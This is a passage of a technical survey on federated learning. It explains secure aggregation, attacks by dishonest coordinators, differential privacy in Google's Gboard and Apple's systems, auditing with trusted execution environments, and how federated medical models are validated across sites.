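C therefore splits its secret among the other clients before the round, using secret sharing. For example, C can hide the number 5 as the height at x = 0 of a line with a random slope, here 5 + 3x, and give out the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Anyone with two of these shares can work out the line and recover the 5. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number such as 17, one share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The real protocol works the same way but requires more shares, so only a large enough group of clients can recover a secret. If too few clients remain, the round fails.

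This creates a problem if C was only slow. Once the coordinator has recovered C's masks, it can add 55 and 81 back to C's late value of 66 and read C's update, 2. Each client therefore adds a second, personal mask and splits it among the others too. At the end, the remaining clients help remove the personal mask of each client that reported and the shared masks of each client that dropped out. They never reveal both for the same client. A dishonest coordinator might tell some clients that C had reported and others that it had dropped out, so the stronger version of the protocol makes clients first sign a common list of the clients that reported.

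Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that, for about a million 16-bit parameters and 1,024 clients, secure aggregation would increase each client's traffic by a factor of 1.73, from about 2.1 MB to about 3.6 MB. For about 17 million parameters and 16,384 clients, the factor was 1.98. These increases are manageable on Wi-Fi. Keeping phones connected through four or five exchanges with the coordinator is harder.

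### What is in use, and protocols with a single message

Secure aggregation has been in production for years. Daly and colleagues report that Google has used a more efficient version to train Gboard language models and the models that help Android users select text. It can handle millions of parameters and thousands of clients per round. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that Google has deployed two generations of these protocols at scale, but that the need to keep phones online has limited their use.

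Newer protocols let each client send its update in one message. Willow, presented at the cryptography conference CRYPTO in 2025, does this with the help of a small committee. Suppose A, B and C encrypt 4, 7 and 2 by adding the secret keys 61, 20 and 48, and totals wrap around at 100. They send 65, 27 and 50, which the coordinator adds to get 142, or 42 after wrapping. The committee helps the coordinator learn only the sum of the keys, which is 129, or 29 after wrapping. Subtracting 29 from 42 gives 13, the sum of the updates. A client that drops out before sending its message leaves no masks behind, because its key isn't part of the sum.

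Real protocols use much stronger encryption and spread the key information across the committee, so no single member can decrypt an update. The committee's work doesn't depend on the length of the update, but it grows with the number of clients. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lighter committee to address this. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) offers another protocol in which each client communicates only once per aggregation.

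In May 2026, Google announced what it calls zero-trust aggregation, which combines a one-message protocol with a type of isolated hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Small committees of phones hold the information needed to unlock the sum. Individual contributions stay encrypted even inside the TEE, so a hardware flaw would not expose them. This matters because researchers regularly find new ways to extract information from TEEs, as Gascón and Raykova acknowledge.

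The announcement concerns statistics about how well software works, not the training of models. Google said the first planned application is SafetyCore, an Android service that supports features such as warnings about unwanted content, but gave no figures for the system's scale or cost. For federated learning, the evidence of production use therefore comes from the older protocols that need several exchanges.

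### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation gives the coordinator the sum of the updates, which can itself reveal private information. If a model counts words, a non-zero total for a word shows that someone in the round used it, but not who. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues recovers even whole sentences. The finished model can also leak training data, which hiding the updates does not prevent. Limiting either leak requires differential privacy.

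The protection also depends on how many participants are independent. In a consortium of two companies, each can subtract its own update from the sum and read the other's. In a consortium of nine, eight members would have to pool their updates to read the ninth's.

A dishonest coordinator can create this situation by surrounding a client with fake ones. If it plays the parts of B and C in the masking example, it knows both of A's masks and can subtract 85 from 89 to get A's update, 4. The cryptography works as designed, but A is the only real client in the round. With 999 fake clients instead of two, the group would look large and safe to A. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues at Google, 2024) calls protection against such fakes a major remaining challenge for secure aggregation.

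Bonawitz and colleagues anticipated the attack. Their protocol for guarding against a dishonest coordinator requires a public register of clients' identities and keys, so that the coordinator can't invent participants. But a coordinator that controls the register can add fake clients to it. Seven years later, Daly and colleagues still listed a register, ideally run by an independent body, as a goal for future systems. A consortium can solve this more easily, since nine companies can check one another's keys before they start.

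A coordinator that can tamper with the model can recover individual clients' gradients without using fake clients. In the LOKI attack, which Guo and colleagues describe, the coordinator sends each client a slightly different model containing an extra module. The differences keep the clients' gradients in separate parts of the sum, so the coordinator can recover each one. Clients could detect the extra module by inspecting the model, and could check that everyone received the same one. Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because they are easy to detect, but that holds only if clients check.

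### Why robust rules fail on a sum

In the masking example, the coordinator receives only the sum of the updates, 13. The updates could be 4, 7 and 2, with a median of 4, or 0, 13 and 0, with a median of 0, so the coordinator can't compute the median from the sum. The trimmed mean, Krum, FLAME, FLTrust and FLDetector also fail, because they all need individual updates. If C sends 52 instead of 2, the sum becomes 63. The coordinator may notice that something is wrong, but it can't identify which client caused it.

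Secure aggregation weakens even norm clipping. The coordinator can't see individual updates, so each client has to clip its own. A model poisoner can skip this step and ruin the sum with one oversized update. The reassuring results for clipping on large fleets of phones therefore don't carry over to secure aggregation unless something forces clients to clip.

Deployers can partly avoid the choice by proving facts about hidden updates, inspecting them inside a TEE, or hiding them in small groups.

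### Proofs about hidden updates

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) makes each client prove that its update stays within a limit, which can apply to each parameter or to the length of the whole update. The client sends a commitment, which fixes the update without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed values obey the limit without revealing anything else about them. The coordinator rejects clients whose proofs fail. Commitments can be added together like the updates themselves, so the coordinator can also check that the final sum matches the updates it accepted.

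The checks mostly add computing time on the client. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023), a later protocol with similar checks, needed up to 80 seconds of computation per client for 250,000 parameters of 16 bits each, and about 10% more traffic than the same protocol without checks. If the time grows in proportion to the model, four million parameters would take about 21 minutes per round. That might be tolerable on a phone charging overnight, but it is a lot to add to a short training task.

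These proofs let the server enforce norm clipping but not the other defences. An update can stay within the limit and still point in a harmful direction, and in the large benchmark of 15 attacks, norm clipping hardly reduced the success of backdoors. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) supports a wider range of checks, including comparisons with a trusted reference. It took 2.4 seconds per round to train a digit recogniser with 100 clients, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, so going from 100 to 5,000 clients would multiply that work by 2,500. All three systems are research prototypes.

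### Inspecting updates inside trusted hardware

A TEE could run any of the screening methods. Clients would encrypt their updates so that only approved code inside the TEE could read them, and that code would reject suspicious updates and release only the combined result. Eichner and colleagues designed a system that could support this, because its processing can start from individual updates and everything stays encrypted outside the TEE until the final release. They propose it for private training and analysis and don't report testing Krum or a screening method inside it, so the overhead of using it this way is unknown.

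TEEs are already in production for tasks simpler than screening. Meta's Papaya uses them for secure aggregation, although Eichner and colleagues note that outsiders can't verify what it runs. Screening updates inside a TEE would need more memory and computation, since FLAME and Krum compare every pair of updates, and it would make the hardware a single point of failure for privacy. Zero-trust aggregation avoids that by keeping individual contributions encrypted inside the TEE, so the code there can't screen them. A deployer therefore has to choose between this additional layer of privacy and the ability to inspect updates. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, could in theory provide both, but it would require much more computation.

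### Hiding updates in small groups

The coordinator can also combine secure aggregation with bucketing, which puts clients into random groups. It then sees only each group's average and applies a robust rule to those averages. This needs no new cryptography, but one malicious client can still corrupt its group's average.

Suppose 1% of 1,000 clients are malicious. The size of the groups determines how many of the averages contain a malicious update:

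| Clients per group | Number of groups | Groups with a malicious client, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 100 | 10 | 65% |

With groups of ten, a robust rule has plenty of honest averages to work with, but with groups of 100, most of the averages are corrupt and the median fails. Smaller groups also reveal more. Ten phones with about 50 short messages each would produce a sum of updates covering roughly 500 sentences, and Shrikanth and colleagues recovered more than 40% of the sentences from a sum of that size in the model that suited their attack. The coordinator would also receive 100 such sums instead of one.

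A consortium has less room to adjust the group size. The nine drug companies could form three groups of three, and the median of the three averages would tolerate one malicious member. But each company's update would be hidden among only three, so if two members of a group shared their updates with the coordinator, it could work out the third. If comparing the averages with the median revealed a bad group, the consortium couldn't tell which of the three members was responsible, because it would have no individual updates to inspect.

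## Differential privacy and proof that the server applied it

Secure aggregation doesn't stop the finished model from leaking training data. Differential privacy limits that leak by adding random noise during training. Google has trained production models this way since 2022. But until 2026, users had to trust that Google's servers added the noise.

### What the guarantee limits

Differential privacy compares two training runs whose data differ in only one record. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, give the standard definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

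Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose an attacker uses the finished model to guess a random six-digit code that someone once typed. If the training data didn't include the code, the guess would be right one time in a million. With ε = 1, including the code raises that chance to at most 2.7 in a million, because e¹ ≈ 2.7. The term δ, which Google sets at 10⁻¹⁰, allows for a very small chance that this limit fails. Researchers call ε a privacy budget because each use of the same data uses up more of it.

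To get this guarantee, the system clips each contribution to a maximum length C, adds the contributions up, and adds Gaussian noise z to the sum. For n contributions uᵢ, the resulting average is

g = (1/n) · (Σᵢ uᵢ · min(1, C/‖uᵢ‖) + z), with z ~ N(0, σ²C²I)

where σ is the noise multiplier. Clipping comes first because the noise has to hide the largest change that any one contribution could make.

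In the earlier norm clipping example, clipping five updates, including a malicious one of 20, to a limit of 1.5 gave a mean of 1.14. With σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 in the sum and 0.3 in the mean, so the server would typically get a mean between 0.84 and 1.44, which is too imprecise to be useful. With 5,000 clients, the same noise would give each client the same protection but shift the mean by only about 0.0003, so the result would still be useful.

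### Whose data, and who adds the noise

Protecting one record may not protect a person, because a phone holds many messages from its owner and a hospital may hold ten records for one patient. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a Google white paper, says the keyboard's guarantee therefore covers everything that one user contributes. Strictly, it covers one device, as *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet gets weaker protection.

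The amount of trust that clients need depends on who adds the noise:

| | Who adds it | Noise in the sum of n updates | Whom a client has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Each client, in full | √n · σC | Nobody |
| Distributed | Each client, a small share | σC | Other clients, and the secure aggregation |
| Central | The coordinator | σC | The coordinator |

Local noise gives the strongest protection but reduces accuracy the most. With 6,500 phones in a round, the sum contains about 81 times as much noise as it would with central noise. In *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018), Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues at Apple argued that traditional local privacy may be too strict for practical use, and designed methods with much larger values of ε. But a little local noise may not stop an attacker. In *Two Models are Better than One* (2022),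 Suliman and Leith attacked Gboard's next-word model and recovered typed words with high accuracy, even when clients added local noise.

With distributed noise, each client adds a small share of the noise to its update, and secure aggregation hides the updates until the shares have combined. Google used this for the models that help Android users select text, but the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, as Daly and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, so Google relied on empirical privacy tests. Malicious clients can also leave out their shares. Google therefore chose central noise, which the server adds, for Gboard's language models. This gives better accuracy but requires an honest server.

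### Training on phones that nobody can sample at random

Differentially private training usually gets much of its protection from random sampling. If the coordinator picks each round's clients at random and keeps the choice secret, an attacker can't tell whether a given person took part, so the system needs less noise. A phone fleet doesn't allow this, because the coordinator can use only the phones that are available. A phone that charges every night at a quiet hour will take part more often than one that rarely charges.

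DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader) gives a strong privacy guarantee without random sampling. It works because the current model depends on the running total of updates. If the server added fresh noise every round, the total after seven rounds would contain seven noise terms. The original version of DP-FTRL instead adds noise to blocks of rounds. The seven-round total then combines rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so it contains only three noise terms.

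Each dose of noise has to be larger, because one round's data now appear in several blocks. In long runs, the running total still contains less noise than it would with fresh noise in each round. If each phone takes part once in 1,024 rounds, its update appears in 11 blocks, so each dose needs 11 times the variance. After 1,023 rounds the running total contains ten such doses, or 110 units of variance, compared with 1,023 units for fresh noise. The typical error is therefore about a third as large.

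The guarantee still depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass before it returns. Google controls both with a timer on the phone. For Spanish in Spain, the company lengthened the wait from 24 to 144 hours. The minimum gap between one phone's contributions rose from 313 rounds to 526, and the privacy budget fell from 0.81 to 0.35.

Those budgets use zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a related measure whose budget ρ is easier to add up over many rounds. A standard formula converts it to ε:

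ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

Google's own conversion is somewhat tighter. For ρ = 0.89 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives 9.9, while Xu and colleagues report 9.01.

### What Google, Apple and Meta have published

In February 2022, Gboard began using its first model with a formal differential privacy guarantee, which predicts the next word in Spanish. By 2023, Google required differential privacy for every new neural language model in Gboard. Daly and colleagues report that Gboard had launched more than thirty such models by October 2024, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

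In the six-digit code example, the smallest ε in that range limits an attacker's chance to 2.7 in a million, but the largest limits it only to 88%. These are worst-case limits and the real risk is probably much lower, but the model with the largest ε has little formal protection.

Small populations get the weakest guarantees, because each phone has to come back sooner. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, no phone can wait more than about 153 rounds. Xu and colleagues published figures for individual next-word models, including these:

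| Model | Estimated devices | Budget (zCDP) | Change in accuracy | Model it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 1.86 | +7.8% | Simple word-sequence model |
| German, Germany | 3.24 million | 0.48 | +12.5% | Simple word-sequence model |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 0.35 | +0.5% | Private neural network, zCDP 0.81 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 0.45 | +0.3% | Neural network without differential privacy |

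The Brazilian result is the best evidence that a network trained on a large fleet of devices can perform well despite the noise, because the private network did as well as a non-private one. The large gains in Portugal and Germany came partly from replacing a simpler kind of model. Google also pretrained the networks on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of private training. The published privacy budgets leave out the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning.

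All of these guarantees depend on the server adding the noise. Google's white paper describes internal safeguards, including access controls, code review, and a service team separate from Gboard's, but outsiders couldn't check them. Ge and colleagues point out that noise makes models less accurate, which gives a company a reason to skip it. They also cite a study that found one component of Apple's differential privacy system running with the protection switched off.

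Apple has published less about its models in production, but *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company prepared one that chooses which app should answer a request to its virtual assistant, for example to play music. In simulations with about 788,000 examples, one per user, private federated training with ε = 2 reached an accuracy of 0.852 with 10,000 devices per round and 0.83 with 1,000, compared with 0.856 for ordinary training. Training with 1,000 devices per round also made only 0.63 passes over the data instead of 6.3, so noise explains only part of the difference. In a separate test, retraining only the top layer of an existing model worked better than retraining all of it.

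Meta's Papaya, which uses trusted hardware for secure aggregation, lets phones compute updates asynchronously. The published design adds no noise, as Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) note in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, so it doesn't limit what the finished model reveals.

### Google's 2026 system

In September 2026, Google published the design of a replacement for the system that had trained Gboard's models. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the first to let outsiders verify central differential privacy in federated learning.

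The system runs on trusted execution environments (TEEs), whose most important feature here is attestation. The processor computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer certifies. Anyone who knows the expected hash can check which software is running.

Training works as follows:

1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the full text of the training program and the hashes of the software that will run it.
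2. The phone checks that the policy is in the log, along with the software of a key manager that itself runs in TEEs.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
4. The key manager releases the decryption key only to TEEs whose attestation matches the policy.
5. The program trains the model inside those TEEs and releases only results with noise.

The published program can also enforce the privacy budget. In an example policy, it stops with an error if the zCDP would exceed 0.58.

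Checking which program runs isn't enough, because an operator could run the right program too often. If it repeated a computation 100 times with fresh noise and averaged the results, only a tenth of the noise would remain. If the noise were the same every time, the operator could run the computation with and without one person's data and subtract the results. Eichner and colleagues described both attacks when they proposed the underlying design in 2024.

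The key manager prevents such repeats by recording every release. For example, if a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it may resume from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It may not resume from an earlier state, because it would then release the model for round 200 a second time.

The new system also reaches more phones. For a Japanese language model, the old system had 35.5 million devices available over 38 days but used data from only 8.5 million. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but did not finish it. The new system collected data from 17.8 million devices in about six days and used all of it. A phone now has to upload its data only once, instead of staying connected while it trains.

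Once the data are on the server, the program can also schedule when each device's data are used to get the most privacy. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the old system used some devices up to eight times, as little as 561 rounds apart. The new system used each device at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. For the same privacy budget of 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54.

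Google then compared an English model from the new system with the one in production, giving each to 3.5 million devices:

| | Production model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Budget (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Approximate ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Highest chance of guessing a six-digit code | 1 in 250 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Typing speed and the share of words users corrected stayed about the same. The paper gives only zCDP, so the values of ε come from the simple conversion formula and assume the δ Google used earlier. Google's tighter conversion would probably lower both values by about a tenth.

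This is strong evidence that verification doesn't have to lower accuracy or take extra time. But the largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Daly, Xiao and colleagues expect much larger models to need graphics processors inside the trusted environment and faster communication between machines.

### What changes when the data leave the phone

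Google's system drops the feature that originally defined federated learning, because the phone now uploads its training data instead of an update. Google argues that control over the data matters more than its location. Every program that may ever read the data is disclosed to the phone in advance, and the keys expire, in one example after 30 days.

However, a failure would do more harm than before. An attacker who breaks the new system's TEEs could read the typed text itself, whereas one who broke into the old server would have found updates, which can reveal text but take work to decode. The training program has to read the examples, so the system can't keep them encrypted inside the TEE as Google's zero-trust aggregation does. A hospital whose rules forbid patient records from leaving the building couldn't use this design.

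Researchers have attacked TEEs in several ways. Takagi and Hasegawa describe four that matter for federated learning:

- An operator can watch which parts of memory a program uses and infer something about the data.
- Attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown exploit the way processors work ahead, and can leak the contents of memory.
- Tampering with the processor's voltage can cause errors that let an attacker skip a security check.
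- SGAxe, an attack on Intel's older SGX technology, could expose the key that signs attestations, so an attacker could forge them.

Google uses newer technology, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Daly, Xiao and colleagues still acknowledge that current TEEs have known security limitations. The 2024 design explicitly excluded physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing, memory access and the like) and processor flaws. Takagi and Hasegawa suggest renting cloud machines, which the customer cannot physically access. This is less reassuring when the company that users want to check is also a cloud provider.

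Eichner and colleagues reply that cheating would require both a hardware flaw and an operator who exploits it. Under the old arrangement, a dishonest operator was enough. The new system therefore protects better against a company that secretly omits the noise, since the company would have to attack its own hardware to do so. It is less clear whether the system also protects better against outside intruders, because it gives them something more valuable to steal.

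The logs also help only if somebody reads them. They show which program ran, but that program may contain a mistake in a privacy calculation, which an auditor has to find. Google may load some settings and data-processing steps without publishing them, so an auditor also has to confirm that the published program's privacy guarantee holds whatever they contain. Someone also needs to inspect the software on the phone, which performs the checks on the owner's behalf.

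### Other ways to check the server

Takagi and Hasegawa of LY Corporation, the Japanese company behind the messaging app LINE, proposed letting phones audit the server in the 2026 proceedings of the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium. Their scheme targets the same danger of repeated rounds. A TEE that crashes has to restart from a saved state, and a dishonest operator could supply an old state.

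In this scheme, the trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps a chain of signed records, each containing a hash of the one before. It randomly picks a group of phones to audit the next round. Each phone checks the attestation and refuses to sign if it has already approved a round that started from the same point. The TEE continues only after well over half of the auditors have signed. An operator who rewinds the chain would have to ask the same phones to sign again, and the honest ones would refuse.

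With ten million phones, 10% of them malicious and another 10% offline, 129 auditors per round are enough to keep the chance of a successful attack over 10,000 rounds to about one in 100 million. Each audit uses about 5 kilobytes of data, and a phone would perform an average of 0.13 audits during training, so the burden on users is negligible.

Deployment is harder because the software that checks an attestation is complicated and would have to work on many kinds of phone. A bug in it could stop all training. Takagi and Hasegawa suggest leaving the check to an outside service such as Intel's, but phones would then have to trust that service too. Takagi and Hasegawa built a prototype of the server part but have not reported using it in production.

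In a consortium, members may want to check one another as well as the coordinator. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary attestation shows which program a machine loaded but not what happened in each round. A member could therefore skip the noise in one round without anyone knowing.

VerifiableFL produces a signed record for every step, such as local training, adding noise or averaging. Each record contains hashes of the step's inputs, code and outputs. An auditor links the records by matching the output hashes of one step to the input hashes of the next, without needing to see any data. If a member sent its update without noise, the noise step would be missing from the chain, and the member's signature on the other records would identify it.

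The system uses the hardware only to guarantee that each step ran correctly, and its programs hold no secret keys that a side channel could leak. In tests with four clients, the extra work slowed training by less than 10% for five larger models, including a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, and by 29% for a very small image model. AMD doesn't allow outsiders to change the relevant firmware, so the team had to emulate part of the attestation, and the full protection doesn't yet exist on real hardware.

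| | Google's 2026 system | LY Corporation's scheme | VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Phones | Phones | Consortia |
| What the client sends | Encrypted training data | Encrypted updates | Updates with noise |
| Who checks | Phones, and anyone who reads the logs | Randomly chosen phones | An auditor |
| What a memory leak in the TEE exposes | Training data | Single updates, if the TEE adds them up | No keys that could forge a record |
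| Status | In production | Prototype | Prototype with partly emulated hardware |

Cryptography could in principle replace the trusted hardware, but it is far too slow. Ge and colleagues report that zero-knowledge proofs of private training can multiply the computation required by more than 1,000, even for models with only 10 million parameters. Running everything in an ordinary processor's TEE made language model training eight to nine times slower. Their own method runs the heavy computation on untrusted graphics processors, while a TEE adds the noise and rechecks random samples of the work, for an overhead of 4% to 15%. They designed it for training in one place, so a federation would have to adapt it.

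### Small federations

Gboard can tolerate its noise because each round averages updates from 6,500 phones. A consortium of nine companies can't hide a whole company's contribution in the same way. With Gboard's noise multiplier of 7, the noise in each parameter of the average would have a standard deviation of 0.78C, where C is the maximum length of an entire update. In a model with 2.4 million parameters, the total noise would be about 1,200 times as long as the longest permitted update. With 6,500 phones, it would be 1.7 times as long, which training can average out over many rounds.

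Reducing the noise doesn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that 500 phones with a noise multiplier of 0.54 gave about the same accuracy as 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7, so accuracy depends roughly on the ratio of clients to noise. To keep that ratio, nine companies would need a multiplier of about 0.01. A single round would then have a zCDP privacy loss of more than 5,000, which provides no protection.

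Protecting single records is much more practical. If nine hospitals each use about 720 patients' records in a training step, they have roughly as many contributions as a Gboard round, so the noise only has to hide one record among about 6,500. If the hospitals don't trust the coordinator, each can add the full noise itself. This triples the noise in the sum, compared with an 81-fold increase for Gboard.

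However, record-level protection weakens when what the members want to hide spans several records. Under zCDP, the privacy budget for a group of k records is up to k² times the budget for one, and a larger budget means a weaker guarantee. For a patient with ten records, the budget is up to 100 times as large. If a drug company contributed 100 structures from one research programme, the budget for the programme would be up to 10,000 times the budget for one structure, so the company would still need contracts and access controls to protect the programme as a whole.

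### Noise and malicious clients

Local privacy noise makes malicious clients harder to contain because it makes honest updates differ more. In the earlier example of four honest clients and one attacker, the best possible guarantee was an error of at most 0.06. If each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of the honest updates rises from 0.0125 to 0.26, and the best possible guarantee weakens to an error of at most 0.30. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* showed that many existing guarantees for robust rules stop holding once honest clients add privacy noise.

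The coordinator could instead apply the robust rule first and add central noise afterwards, but it may need much more noise. Suppose 50 clients send −1.5 and 50 send 1.5. One more client, sending a value between those two, can move the median by up to 3 but the mean by only about 0.03. To hide that client in the worst case, the median needs about 100 times as much noise as the mean. Clipping followed by an ordinary mean avoids this problem, which helps explain why it is the robust rule that private systems use.

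Differential privacy offers some protection against backdoors because it limits how much one device can change the model, but the guarantee weakens quickly when attackers cooperate. With Gboard's new budget of 0.215, ten colluding phones have a combined budget of up to 21.5, or an ε of about 66, which rules out practically nothing. Differential privacy suppresses patterns unique to one person and keeps those many people share, so if a thousand phones send the same trigger phrase, the model may well learn it despite the noise. Any real protection then has to come from clipping, which does little against backdoors, or from noise strong enough to mask useful patterns as well as the backdoor.

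Google's 2026 system also helps against poisoning, because phones now send training examples and the published program computes and clips the updates. An attacker who takes over a phone can no longer return an arbitrary update or skip the clipping, as was possible under secure aggregation, but can still poison the training data by uploading invented text.

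## Validating the data and the trained model without pooling the data

Clipping, noise and encryption do not show whether the training data are correct or whether the trained model works. A company that holds all its data in one place can inspect the data, set some aside for testing and look up the records behind a strange result, but nobody in a federation can do this across all the data.

### What nobody can see

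Suppose two hospitals train a model that uses blood glucose. One records it in milligrams per decilitre, where a typical value is 99, and the other in millimoles per litre, where the same concentration is 5.5. Each hospital's data look normal to its own staff. A simple chart of the pooled data would show two separate clusters, but nobody can draw it because the data stay at each hospital.

The European Union briefing warns that, without pooling the data, nobody can compare one source with another or check the quality of the data as a whole, and it may be hard to tell whether a source is credible. Duplicates can also make the model look better than it is, because if two hospitals treated the same patient, one may train the model on that patient's records while the other tests it on them.

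The sites also have no common test set. If a model is 90% accurate at one hospital and 80% at another, you can't tell from the scores alone whether the second hospital has harder cases, worse labels or patients the model doesn't suit.

Debugging also gets harder. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues warn in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (PLOS Computational Biology, 2026) that engineers can see less of the training results once a project moves from public examples to real records. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues call this kind of obscurity "federation opacity" in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025). This adds to the usual difficulty of explaining what a neural network does.

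### Checking the data where they are

The members can start by agreeing on a schema that lists each field's unit, permitted values and missing-value code. Each site then runs the same checking program on its own data. A rule that rejects glucose values below 20 milligrams per decilitre would catch the unit error above. The European Union briefing also recommends checking that each site's sensors and format converters work, and that all sites sample and normalise their data in the same way.

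Next, the sites can share summary statistics, such as the number of records, the mean of each field and the share of missing values. If site k has nₖ records with a mean of mₖ, the mean over all sites is

m = Σₖ nₖmₖ / Σₖ nₖ

so the coordinator can compute it exactly without seeing a record. Comparing the separate means, 99 and 5.5, reveals the unit error at once. If the hospitals use secure aggregation for their statistics and have equally many patients, the coordinator sees only the overall mean of 52.25. That looks wrong, but it doesn't show which hospital to call. The members therefore have to decide which statistics each site will reveal. Small counts need care, because a table with a single case of a rare disease may identify the patient, so sites can withhold counts below an agreed minimum.

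Two sites can find duplicates using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that identifies the entries two lists share without revealing the rest.

The briefing also describes two ways to judge a site's data by their effect on the model. One is to add the site's update and see whether predictions improve. This requires a source of test data and, like update screening, can penalise a hospital with unusual patients. The other is to measure how far local training moves the model's parameters. Research conflicts on how to interpret a larger movement, which may indicate better data when sites are alike and worse data when they differ. Neither measure is a good reason to exclude a site.

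The checks themselves need testing. Ellrott and colleagues advise starting with two sites and a public or synthetic example dataset that both can see in full. The team plants faults in the data, such as a shifted population, added noise, or "N/A" entries at only one site, and sees which ones the pipeline misses. Ellrott and colleagues also suggest beginning with simple models such as decision trees, because they make faults in the data and software easier to find. For every later run, the team should record the versions of the code and each dataset so that it can link a sudden drop in accuracy to whatever changed.

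All of this catches only the faults that somebody thought to look for. If doctors at one hospital consistently misdiagnose a disease, their records can pass every check on format, range and missing values.

### Testing the model at every site

Each site sets aside test data before training starts, keeping all of one patient's records on the same side of the split. After training, the coordinator sends the model to every site, and each returns its counts of right and wrong predictions. Adding these counts gives exact overall results. If the model catches 90 of 100 cases at one hospital and 10 of 50 at another, its overall recall (the share of real cases it catches) is 100/150, or 67%. This combined figure doesn't show that recall is only 20% at the second hospital.

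The coordinator can't calculate some measures, such as the overall AUC (area under the curve), by averaging the sites' results. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and in a federation the two cases may be at different sites. The coordinator can approximate the overall AUC if each site sends a histogram of its scores for positive cases and another for negative ones.

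These tests rely on honest reporting. A site could test on its training data by mistake or invent its counts, and a coordinator without access to the data would be unlikely to notice.

Good results at the participating sites also don't show that the model will work elsewhere. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stronger tests. Held-out-site validation uses a site that took no part in training, external validation uses an independent institution, registry or country, and temporal validation uses data from a later period. A consortium of nine can leave out each member in turn, but this takes nine training runs, and each tests a model trained on eight members' data rather than the final model.

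Shi, Li and Cai (2026), in *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, report that six institutions trained five kinds of network to classify thyroid nodules. Accuracy was 74% to 80% on the institutions' own images, but 56% to 76% on 100 images from a seventh institution. With only 100 images, each external figure has a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points, which is too small to explain the 56% result.

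External validation can also support federated training. Li and colleagues report that a model for detecting a disease of the heart muscle, trained at three sites, reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96 in external validation, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 for models trained at a single site. In a study of deaths after heart valve replacement at 16 Dutch hospitals, federated training reached an AUC of 0.67, almost the same as the 0.68 for pooled training. However, the model's calibration varied between hospitals. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10% die. AUC can't detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients.

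### A model that ranked well and missed almost half of the anomalies

In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) show how much damage this can do. They trained a simple model (logistic regression) to detect anomalies in the activity of connected devices. Eight clients held data from industrial and other networked equipment, and two held data from medical devices. All ten took part in each of the 20 rounds of FedAvg. For each trace (a summary of a stretch of device activity), the model estimated the probability that it was anomalous and raised an alarm if the probability was at least 0.5.

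| | Pooled training | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Anomalies caught, out of 15,420 | 15,319 | 8,174 |
| Recall, all devices | 0.993 | 0.530 |
| Recall, medical devices | 0.995 | 0.290 |
| Recall, other devices | 0.992 | 0.917 |
| False alarms, out of 7,278 normal traces | 484 | 14 |

The AUC can stay the same while recall falls sharply. Suppose three normal traces score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and four anomalies score 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. Every anomaly ranks above every normal trace, so the AUC is a perfect 1. A threshold of 0.2 catches all four anomalies, but a threshold of 0.5 misses two of them.

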